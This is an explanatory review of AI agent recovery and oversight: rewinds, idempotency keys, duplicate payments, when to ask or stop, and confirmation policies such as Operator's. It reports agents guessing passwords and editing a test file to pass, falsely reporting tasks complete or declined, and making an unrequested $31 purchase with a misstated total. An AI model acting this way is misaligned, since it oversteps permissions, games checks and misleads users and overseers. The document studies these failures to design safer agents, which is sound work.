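Even a checkpoint that restores perfectly can be the wrong place to resume if the agent has since completed work that depends on the steps it would redo. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars, lists possible meeting times, then picks one and sends invitations. If the list turns out to be based on an outdated calendar, the assistant can return to the first step and make a new one. But the invitations have already gone out, and the time they give may not be on the new list.

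DART therefore checks each restore point before using it. The point must belong to the failed subtask, and resuming there must not reopen unrelated work. No completed later step may have used the result that the agent is about to redo, and the rewind must not cross an effect the developers have marked as irreversible. DART picks the latest point that passes. If none does, it reruns the whole task instead of rewinding.

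In simulated navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks where later work was at risk, DART recovered by repeating one or two actions, while rerunning everything took 16 to 29. Returning to the start of the failed subtask without DART's checks didn't work in any of the three. In one scheduling test, restoring a checkpoint in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, also failed where DART succeeded. DART allowed 35 of 47 attempted recoveries and blocked the other 12. An audit found none of the 35 unsafe.

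This is more selective than WebOperator's rule, which discards every earlier state after a destructive action. But it needs much more preparation, because developers have to describe the subtasks and their effects in advance, which they can't do for a website the agent has never visited. Yang and colleagues treat rerunning the whole task as always safe, but an agent that reruns the hotel task will book a second room.

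### How idempotency keys normally prevent duplicates

Ordinary software also has to deal with payment requests that time out. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Charging a card isn't idempotent by itself, so developers attach an idempotency key, which is a unique reference for one intended payment:

1. The program creates a reference, such as a long random number, and saves it.
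2. The program sends the reference with the payment request.
3. The server charges the card and stores the result under that reference.
4. If no answer arrives, the program sends the same request with the same reference.
5. If the server has already seen the reference, it returns the stored result. If it hasn't, it charges the card now.

The program doesn't need to know whether the first request arrived, because the retry is safe in either case.

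Keys also work well for AI agents. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a test called LIMBO, in which agents use six simulated services, including billing, email and a ticket system, through software tools instead of web pages. LIMBO injects faults such as timeouts, then checks a hidden record of what each service did. Most of the services didn't accept keys at first. When Li made them all accept keys, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

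The few remaining duplicates came from agents that misused keys. Agents retried with the original key 432 times while a delayed first request was still on its way, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. When the first request had no key, 68% of 56 retries caused one. In two more cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates.

### Why a restored agent pays twice

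Keys stop preventing repeated actions if a rewind erases the agent's copy of the key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob, using a reference number as the key. A later step crashes, and the framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent no longer has the old reference number, so it creates a new one. The bank has no record of the new number and accepts the request as a separate payment. Bob receives $1,000, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

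A conventional program avoids this because it sends the same request when it runs again, but a language model writes the request afresh each time, and the details can differ. Turning off the model's deliberate randomness doesn't guarantee identical text, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the output.

To test this, the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejects repeated reference numbers. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, compared with none of the 10 without one.

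This is a small test with one model, but a stronger model would probably have the same problem, since it can't reuse a number it no longer has. In LIMBO, by contrast, agents almost always kept the same key when they retried, because the key was still in their context. Reusing the key therefore depends on whether it survives the rewind.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with side effects in all of them. Users of CrewAI reported duplicate emails, users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges, and LangGraph's tools could run again when an agent resumed. These bugs had various causes, some unrelated to restoring a checkpoint. The reports don't show how often duplicates happen, and developers may have fixed some of the bugs since the survey in March 2026. A restored agent may also still hold an approval it has already used, so services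 should keep their own record of used approvals.

One way to avoid random references is to compute the key from the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time. A restored agent that writes exactly the same request within the same time window would then get the same key. But the key changes if the agent words the request differently or retries after the window ends. Two identical purchases made close together could also get the same key, even if the user wants both.

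### A log of effects outside the agent's memory

ACRFence is also the name of the solution that Zheng and colleagues propose. It sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a log of every action that the agent can't undo, which a rewind doesn't erase. After a restore, a small model compares each new request with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at the ones that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. There are two main outcomes:

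- **Replay:** If the new request means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the saved response and doesn't send anything. The restored agent in the example would get the original confirmation of the $500 transfer.
- **Branch:** If the request differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.

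Zheng and colleagues had not implemented any of this. Their experiments only demonstrate the problem, and they acknowledge that the model doing the comparison could misclassify requests.

Identical requests seem especially hard to classify as new or repeated. If a user wants two $500 transfers to Bob and the agent restores after the first, the second looks like a repeat. In their later paper on safe restores, Zheng and colleagues prove that even a complete list of calls and approvals isn't enough to settle such cases. The record must also link each call to the action it belongs to, such as "purchase 42". A restored call for purchase 42 then reuses the existing approval, while purchase 43 needs its own. They checked the core of this method with computer-verified proofs and tested it. However, the method requires a formal description of the task, which a web agent on an unfamiliar site rarely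 has.

ACRFence returns the saved response to a repeated request, but if the payment timed out, there is no response to return, and the log shows only that the agent tried to pay.

### Treating "unknown" as a state of its own

Strong models already check whether an action took effect before they repeat it. In LIMBO, when a request succeeded but its reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

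The check fails when the first request is still on its way. When the service acted on the request 90 seconds late, the frontier models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found no result from the first request and sent another, and then both took effect. In all 123 runs where the agent waited at least a minute before trying again, it still caused a duplicate. Almost all of those agents had waited only as long as the service's records normally take to update, which doesn't allow for a delay in the request itself.

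Li proves that the agent can't solve this problem just by checking the site, however often it checks. In the hotel example, the payment request might be lost, or the hotel might process it after a delay of *d* minutes. Until then, "My bookings" is empty in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that always gets the room when the request is lost must eventually pay again, say within *T* minutes. If *d* is longer than *T* plus the time the page takes to update, the agent will also pay again when the request is only delayed, and the user will be charged twice.

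The proof leaves one way out, which is to know the longest possible delay. If the hotel always processes payments within ten minutes and its bookings page updates within two, the agent can wait twelve minutes and trust what it sees. Websites rarely publish such a limit. Li tested several waiting times with delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Approach | Completed with no duplicate | Average simulated time |
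|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| The service accepts keys | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

A web agent usually can't use the last option, because checkout pages built for people have no field for an idempotency key. Some sites include an order number in the checkout page that the browser sends with the payment, and this number may work in the same way. If so, paying again from the same page keeps the original order number, while going back to the list of rooms and starting over creates a new one. The agent should therefore look for a way to resume the existing order before starting another, though it often can't tell whether the site will detect a repeated payment.

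The harness can help by keeping its own record of the payment, stored where a rewind can't change it. It should write the entry just before the agent presses "Pay", so that a crash can't lose it, and include the hotel, dates, price, time and any order number. The payment then has one of four statuses:

| Status | Evidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The agent hasn't pressed "Pay" | Pay |
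| Failed | The site reports that the bank declined the card | Fix the problem and pay again |
| Completed | A booking number or confirmation email | Continue without paying |
| Unknown | The agent pressed "Pay" but has no confirmation | Look again, resume the same order or ask the user |

After the timeout, the status is "unknown". It changes to "completed" if the agent finds the booking, but an empty bookings page doesn't change it to "failed", however many times the agent checks. If the agent rewinds while the status is still "unknown", the harness should show it this entry and block any new payment for the same stay.

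An agent that can't look up its past actions may be safer. One of LIMBO's services had no way to list them, and the frontier models using it asked a simulated human operator in 87% of the runs where a request had gone through despite an error. They caused duplicates in 13% of those runs, compared with about 30% for services that let them check records but didn't accept keys. When they could check, the models seem to have been too confident that an empty list meant the request had failed. The final reports were also unreliable, since agents described the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

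### What current rewind features restore

Several developer tools now offer a rewind feature, and each restores only part of what an agent can change. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the feature in the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The feature restores files the agent changed with its three editing tools and deletes files it created with them. It doesn't reverse changes the agent made through shell commands, such as overwriting a file.

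The SDK's file rewind also leaves the conversation unchanged, so the agent's context still contains the edits that were undone. This is close to the version of AgentRewind that left the context unchanged. A developer who uses the feature should probably tell the agent which files were reverted.

| Feature | What it restores | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| File rewind in the Claude Agent SDK | Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Changes from shell commands, the conversation, outside services |
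| Session rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit | The agent's session | Outside services, as Google's documentation warns |
| Checkpoints in LangGraph | The agent's saved progress | Outside services, where tools may act again |

None of these features would reverse a hotel booking, so the agent would still need a compensating action.

Rollback is rare in research on agents with lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on such agents and related topics and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. That count covers systems that correct a stored fact, offset the steps of an unfinished task, or reverse an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last group is the rarest.

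## Deciding when to stop and ask

After the hotel timeout, an agent that finds no booking can look again, ask the user or stop. It faces similar choices whenever it is unsure of its next action, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Asking about everything would save the user no work, but an agent that never asks will eventually make a serious mistake.

### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake

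Suppose the agent is about to take an action, and:

- *q* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if it is wrong.
- *h* is the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time.
- *e* is the chance that the user fails to catch the error.

If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is *qL*. If it asks, the user misses a share *e* of the errors, so the expected loss is *qLe* + *h*. Asking has the lower expected loss when *qL*(1 − *e*) is greater than *h*.

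If *q* = 4%, *e* = 20% and *h* = $2, the left side for a $300 non-refundable booking is 0.04 × $300 × 0.8 = $9.60, so the agent should ask. For a mistake that would cost $3, the left side is about $0.10, so the agent should continue. The break-even loss is $62.50.

This rule is a simple case of the value of information in decision theory, where a question is worth as much as it is expected to improve the decision that follows. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate this value directly. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, simulates answers to several possible questions, and calculates how much each question would improve its choice. It asks the most valuable question, or acts if no question would improve the choice enough to justify asking.

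The more common method is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this ignores the stakes. An agent that is 96% sure would treat the $300 booking and the $3 slip the same way. The right threshold also depends on the penalty for asking. In a guessing game that mixed animals with higher-scoring medical diagnoses, the best threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 90% when each question deducted 0.01 points and 50% when it deducted 0.10.

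Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, flight choices and a simulated shop. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The tests also gave every question a known penalty, whereas a real user's *h* depends on whether they are at their desk or asleep.

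### When the agent can rewind instead

If the agent can reverse some of its mistakes, *L* should be replaced by the average loss per error after reversals. If the agent notices and reverses a share *s* of its errors, with a loss of *c* each time, that average is *sc* + (1 − *s*)*L*.

If the $300 booking has free cancellation, reversing it might cost $1 in time and computing. An agent that notices 90% of its errors before the cancellation deadline loses on average 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $300 = $30.90 per error, so asking is worth 0.04 × $30.90 × 0.8 = $0.99 and the agent should go ahead. If it notices only half of them, free cancellation saves less, so asking is worth $4.82 and the agent should ask.

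For a wrong filter or menu, *c* is tiny and rewinding is almost always better than asking. But rewinding can ruin an attempt that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off with three numbers: the share of tasks the agent fails on its own (*p*), the share of those failures that stepping in rescues (*r*), and the share of successes that stepping in disrupts (*d*). Stepping in changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

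One study tested interventions triggered by a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it gave a random failing example a higher risk score than a random successful one 94% of the time. When the critic raised an alarm, the harness either undid the latest action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions cut one model's success rate from 64% to about 38%. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, stepping in rescued 12% of another model's failing runs but derailed 56% of its successful ones, so it would help only if the model failed more than 82% of the time. The model failed about 89% of the time, and the best gain in the full test was 2.8 percentage points.

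Undoing the latest action was a crude form of rewinding, since that action often isn't the one that caused the problem. Asking the user should disrupt the task less, because the agent can carry on unchanged if the user approves. So when an alarm is doubtful, looking again or asking is probably better than undoing something.

In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) uses a mathematical model to derive an agent's best response to a failure. The agent should repair the plan if the failure affects little of it, make a new plan if it affects most of it, and abandon the goal or pass it to a person if even a new plan isn't worthwhile. If one step of an eight-step plan breaks and every step depends on the one before, the agent must recheck 4.5 steps on average, compared with one if the steps are independent. Hotel bookings are close to the dependent case, because a new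 date changes the available rooms, the price and the cancellation terms. The model also includes a penalty for changing a plan that other people rely on, such as colleagues who have already booked trains. Tewari checked the results numerically but didn't test them on working agents.

### Why the chance of error is hard to estimate

The agent can often read *L* from the page, but *q* is harder to estimate. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less accurate for medical diagnoses. If a model misreads a date with high confidence, its estimate of *q* will be low even though the true value is 100%.

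A developer could use the agent's record instead. But if the agent made 4 mistakes in its last 100 bookings, its true error rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%, and it may be different on a site the agent has never visited. For the $300 booking, the value of asking is then between $2.40 and $24, so asking is worthwhile either way. For a $60 purchase, the range is $0.48 to $4.80, and the record isn't enough to decide whether to ask. A rough estimate of *q* is good enough for very cheap or very expensive actions, but the decision is harder for those in between.

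### Triggers that don't need a probability

Developers can avoid some of this by choosing visible conditions that call for a particular response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A page fails to load, and the agent has submitted nothing | Retry two or three times, with pauses |
| A payment or message gets no answer | Check whether it took effect, then ask |
| The agent repeats itself without making progress | Rewind and try another route once or twice, then stop |
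| The agent notices a wrong choice before submitting it | Rewind |
| A password, code or necessary detail is missing | Ask |
| The user's instructions conflict | Ask before doing any part of the task |
| The action needs permission that the agent lacks | Ask the person who can give it |
| The agent has low confidence | Look again, or ask if a mistake would be costly |
| The site can't do what the user wants | Stop and report |
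| The agent reaches its limit on steps, time or spending | Stop and report |

An agent can pause the task to ask a question, or it can end the attempt and leave a report. Ending the attempt makes sense when nobody is available to answer and waiting would do less harm than guessing.

Retry limits should depend on the action. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) suggests passing the task to a person after about three identical calls, after an unusually long delay, or when the task needs difficult judgement. Three attempts are reasonable for loading a page, but the agent should hand off after one click on "Pay" that gets no response. Xu's experiment provides almost no evidence for these triggers. The monitored agent succeeded about 8 percentage points more often than the unmonitored one, but it made only three handoffs in 517 runs, so the handoffs can't explain the difference.

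A step limit caps wasted effort but doesn't reveal the problem. It also has to be high enough to let slow attempts succeed. In ClawBench, a limit of 64 operations would have cut off about half of the best model's successful attempts.

An agent should ask about conflicting instructions early because it may otherwise carry out the part it can't reverse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this and seven other reasons to stop, including missing details, failed tools and risks that appear partway through a task. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

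The AgentAbstain benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single change. It gets credit only for handling both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs correct. On average, models got 67% of pairs right when a tool was missing, but only 33% when instructions conflicted and 28% when evidence conflicted.

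The models didn't seem to take the stakes into account. They held back correctly in 58.5% of cases where acting would change something and 61.8% of cases where the task was only to report information. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted and then told the user they hadn't or were declining to. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

In 74% of the failures where the trigger appeared during the task, the agent had already received the relevant information but carried on, so more careful observation wouldn't have fixed most of these failures.

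### Stuck agents that keep going

The most detailed study of this problem uses coding agents. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 software repair tasks that agents could normally attempt and planted one of twelve faults in each run. The faults call for four different responses:

- **Get outside help.** Six faults block the repair itself, for example by making the source files read-only.
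- **Save the work and report what is unverified.** Three faults prevent testing but still allow useful edits.
- **Retry.** Two faults clear after one or two failures.
- **Report that there is nothing to fix.** In one condition, the bug is already gone.

The researchers ran eight models in 19,371 total runs, with a limit of 80 steps each. For each fault that didn't clear by itself, they defined the evidence an agent needs before it can reasonably conclude what is wrong. For instance, a denied edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions is enough, but a single "permission denied" message isn't. Software then marked the step at which the agent in each run had enough evidence.

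In runs where the agent needed outside help, it collected enough evidence to recognize this 98.6% of the time, after 7.5 steps on average. It then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs continued to the limit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step 13, but it tried to guess passwords at step 69 and altered a test file at step 74 so that the tests would run substitute code instead of the locked file.

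In the runs that needed outside help, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. A stuck agent that stops has fewer opportunities for unsafe behavior, although the finding doesn't prove that persistence causes it.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with an extra tool that let the agent send a ticket to a person, along with instructions for when to use it. Agents could already stop honestly without this tool, by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The extra option still made a big difference in the runs that needed outside help:

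| Measure | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps of having enough evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Continued until the system stopped the run | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after having enough evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The effect depended on the model. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit even without the option. Haiku 4.5 reached it in 90.4% of runs without the option and 25.8% with it. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely reached the limit either way, but it sent a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed help and usually submitted unverified work.

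The option to send a ticket also led some agents to give up too soon. In one condition, the service that runs the agent's commands failed twice and then recovered. In ten of 816 runs, the agent sent a ticket before the service recovered and submitted no repair. In 14 similar runs, the agent kept going and produced a repair, and eight of those repairs passed the tests.

For Qwen3-Coder 30B, the researchers added a monitor to the harness. It used fixed rules to recognise combinations of errors, such as a denied edit and a refused permission change on the same file. It then reminded the model of those errors, supplied a partly completed ticket, and left the model to decide whether to send it. If the model sent a ticket, a script removed the fault and let the model continue.

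On 102 new tasks with five lasting faults, the monitor raised the share of runs with a ticket from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. It raised no false alarms on 149 tasks without a fault.

The improvement came from runs with file errors, more of which ended in a repair when the source file was read-protected or write-protected, or when the disk was full or read-only. When the service that runs commands went down permanently, successful repairs fell from 32 to 26. This drop is probably chance, because the monitor sends no reminders about connection errors. It sends none because a few failed connections don't show whether an outage will last. The same uncertainty makes the hotel timeout difficult.

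Tickets are useful only if the recipient can act on them. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 tickets without knowing which model wrote each one. It rated 74.1% sufficient for someone to start work and 25.9% partial, meaning the recipient would need important clarification. It rated none insufficient.

| Model | Tickets rated sufficient | Runs with a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 91% |
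| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 87% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 72% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 94% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53% | 82% |

Nearly all tickets described the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. But 35.7% left out part of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had made or whether it had tested them. In a hotel booking, a similar ticket would report that the payment page timed out but omit that the agent had pressed "Pay".

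These ratings measure whether a ticket contains the right kinds of information, not whether that information is true. No human checked the ratings. The judge, one of the models in the study, rated its own tickets highest, which could reflect real quality or a bias toward its own style.

### How far the coding results carry over to websites

All four responses apply to web agents. An agent should ask for help when it needs a login that the user hasn't provided. If an application form saves but its confirmation page won't load, the agent should keep the saved form and report what it couldn't confirm. It should retry a page that has failed once, and if it finds an existing booking for the same night, it should report that booking instead of making another.

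The evidence is much less clear on websites, though. A read-only file produces an explicit error, while a hotel site might show "Something went wrong" for a missing postcode, a declined card or a broken server. Chen and colleagues could also treat an outage as lasting after three failed connections because they had designed the temporary outage to end after two, but an agent on a real website doesn't know how many attempts a temporary outage will last.

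Continuing for too long is also riskier on a live website than in the coding tests, where it mostly wasted computing. An agent that keeps trying passwords might lock the user out. An explicit option to ask would probably help the web agents that loop at anti-bot checks, but these results don't show by how much. The tickets also took up nobody's time in the main experiment, because each run ended when the agent sent one.

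A retry rule from a follow-up test of coding agents seems worth copying. When a connection failed, the harness retried at most twice, after waits of one and two seconds. It repeated the original command only if that command was on a short list of harmless queries. Otherwise it ran a neutral command to check whether the service was back. Similarly, if a payment request timed out, a web harness could reload a help page to check the connection without resending the payment. The rule didn't significantly improve success in the coding test, partly because the agents already recovered from every temporary outage by themselves.

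### Passing the task to a stronger model

An agent doesn't always need a person. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, describe a system in which a small, cheap model starts each computer task and passes it to a stronger one when the task seems likely to fail. (It is unrelated to the LEASH framework that screens journal submissions.)

The signal comes from the small model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while reading the task and choosing actions. The developers first run the small model on a set of reference tasks and save its hidden states, labelled by whether the work succeeded. During a new task, the system calculates:

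uncertainty = (distance from past successes)² − (distance from past failures)²

A high score means the current state looks more like the failures. The system checks the score before the task starts and after each of the small model's actions. This adds little computation because the model already produces its hidden states, but it only works if the developer can read the model's internals.

Wang and colleagues set the thresholds by choosing what share of tasks they were willing to hand over. The first threshold hands over the 25% of reference tasks with the highest initial scores. The second hands over a third of the rest, bringing the total to 50%. On new tasks, the total ranged from 43% to 64%.

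LEASH was tested on 262 tasks from OSWorld, with Claude Opus 5 as the stronger model. The random baseline hands over about the same share of tasks without using the signal.

| Small model | Success alone | Success with random handoff | Success with LEASH | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
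| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | $0.36 |

Opus 5 alone completed 72.90% of tasks at $0.5094 per task. The best LEASH set-up completed 73.66% at $0.4117, a saving of 19%. The difference in success was only two tasks, so LEASH didn't clearly beat Opus 5 here. LEASH also used Opus 5 as a manager to plan each task and check progress, while the Opus-only runs had no manager.

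The signal predicts individual mistakes poorly. For the two models with published figures, its AUROC for failures during a task was 0.61 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It is good enough for choosing which tasks to hand over, because a needless handoff wastes only about $0.40 of computing, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to press "Pay" without asking.

After the handoff, the small model still processes the stronger model's history at every third step and proposes an action, which the system never carries out. If the uncertainty score is very high, the system discards the stronger model's next action before executing it and asks the stronger model to think again with more effort. With this feature, success rose from 67.9% to 73.7% for less than a cent per task. Some of the gain is probably chance, since success also rose from 69.3% to 74.5% on handed-over tasks where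 the small model never triggered a rethink.

### When only the user will do

Whether a stronger model can stand in for the user depends on what the agent lacks:

| What is missing | Example | Can a stronger model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agent can't operate the hotel's calendar | Yes |
| Public information | Whether breakfast is included | Usually |
| The user's preference | A twin room or a double | Only if the user has already expressed it |
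| Private access | A code sent to the user's phone | No |
| Permission | Paying a $200 cancellation fee | No |

A stronger model also can't see whether the hotel charged the card, so it would be in much the same position after the timeout.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it is allowed to do. The agent keeps a record of its permissions, which changes only after a verified permission event. A model that is 99% sure the user would agree to a fee still lacks permission to pay it. The cost rule therefore applies only to actions the user has already authorised. If the user set a $50 limit on fees, the agent must ask about a $60 fee even if paying it is obviously sensible. Some products go further and require approval for every purchase.

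Within those permissions, a stronger model can make a useful first check. Suppose it costs $0.10 and catches half of the errors. With *q* = 4%, checking a $60 purchase saves an average of 0.04 × $60 × 0.5 = $1.20, well above the $0.10 cost. Asking the user instead would save $1.92 and cost $2. For the $300 booking, the model's check reduces the error rate to about 2%, so asking the user as well still saves 0.02 × $300 × 0.8 = $4.80. This assumes the user is as likely to catch the remaining errors as the others, which may be optimistic if the wrong detail is hard to spot.

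### Asking too much and asking too little

Models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three models incomplete workplace tasks and let them question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task, and Claude asked its first halfway through. Newer models may behave differently.

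To find out when an answer is still useful, the researchers also turned off questions and supplied the missing information at fixed points. On a set of short tasks that use software tools, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
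| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A goal is missing when the instructions don't specify what result the user wants, and an input is missing when they don't specify which data to use. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the large drop for goals suggests that the hotel agent should ask "Which city?" immediately and can wait a little before asking which loyalty number to use.

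These figures measure whether the agent finishes the task, so they understate the value of a late question that prevents harm. If the agent discovers just before payment that the room is non-refundable, asking the user may not make the original plan work, but it can still save them $300.

Each extra question also makes later ones less useful if the user starts approving them without reading. In the $300 example, if frequent questions raised *e* from 20% to 60%, the value of asking before payment would fall from $9.60 to $4.80. The agent can reduce this by asking about the dates, budget and room type in one message at the start, then asking again only if something important changes.

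## Confirmation before consequential actions

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will pay for the wrong dates if it is confident they are right. A confirmation policy avoids this by listing the kinds of action that always need the user's approval, such as purchases, messages and changes to who can see a document. The agent pauses only when it reaches one of these actions. In the hotel example, it would compare rooms and fill in the form without interrupting the user, then ask them to approve the booking before it pays.

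OpenAI has used such a policy for its web agents since January 2025 and has published several tests of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have since moved most approvals in their coding tools from the user to a second model.

### The rules for Operator

Operator was a web agent that OpenAI released as a preview for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's safety tests, explains how the company chose its rules. It sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The result was roughly four levels of control:

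| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free action | Continues without asking | Searching for shoes |
| Confirmation | Pauses for approval | Buying the shoes, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Watch mode | Works only while the user supervises | Using an email site |
| Refusal | Declines the task | Buying or selling shares |

OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users. The model made 13 troublesome errors, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food.

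OpenAI then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks that involved risky actions. The agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where the policy required it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

That estimate seems to assume that users catch almost every mistake they are shown. If the agent asks before a share *c* of risky actions and the user misses a share *e* of the errors shown, confirmations prevent a share *c*(1 − *e*) of all errors. With *c* = 92% and *e* = 20%, the reduction is 74%. A user could easily miss the error in the medication reminder, because a confirmation with the wrong date looks almost the same as one with the right date.

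### Confirmation rates in later agents

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with a version of o3, its reasoning model at the time. The confirmation rate rose to 94%, and the agent asked before every financial transaction in the test. Two months later came ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research and coding tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with both versions of Operator:

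| Agent | Rate in its own release report | Rate in the ChatGPT agent report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The three agents' results are too close to show a clear improvement from one to the next. OpenAI adds that 91.0% is an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the evaluation.

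ChatGPT agent's confirmation rate was much higher for the most serious actions. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These rates matter more than the overall rate, since a missed confirmation for a small edit usually does little harm. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, which makes the perfect scores hard to interpret. If the test had 100 purchases and the agent asked every time, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

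These rates also don't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be useless.

### The $31 eggs

Geoffrey Fowler's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (Washington Post, 2025) describes a case in which Operator acted without asking for confirmation. Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, which also gave it access to his saved payment cards.

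Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. It moved to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had spent $31.43, of which $13.19 was for eggs and $18.24 was for delivery, other fees and a tip. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates this to 7 February 2025, about two weeks after Operator's release.

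OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was investigating why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. The o3 version's perfect score on transactions in May suggests some progress, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that test included requests like Fowler's, where the user never asked to buy anything.

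Even if Operator had asked Fowler to confirm the purchase, it might have given him the wrong price. It reported a total of $19.68 afterward, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. In another of his tests, Operator reported that an internet plan cost $13 a month when the page listed it as $13 less than the $68 he was paying.

A confirmation that the agent writes from its own reading of the page will repeat any misreading. Showing the user the checkout page, or a total that comes directly from the shop, would be safer. For the hotel, the user should see the dates, the full price with tax, and the cancellation terms.

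### Watch mode

Watch mode makes the user supervise the agent on sensitive sites. If the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, the software pauses the agent until they return. Operator used it on email services, where the agent might reveal private information by accident. At launch, ChatGPT agent turned on watch mode when it entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the task.

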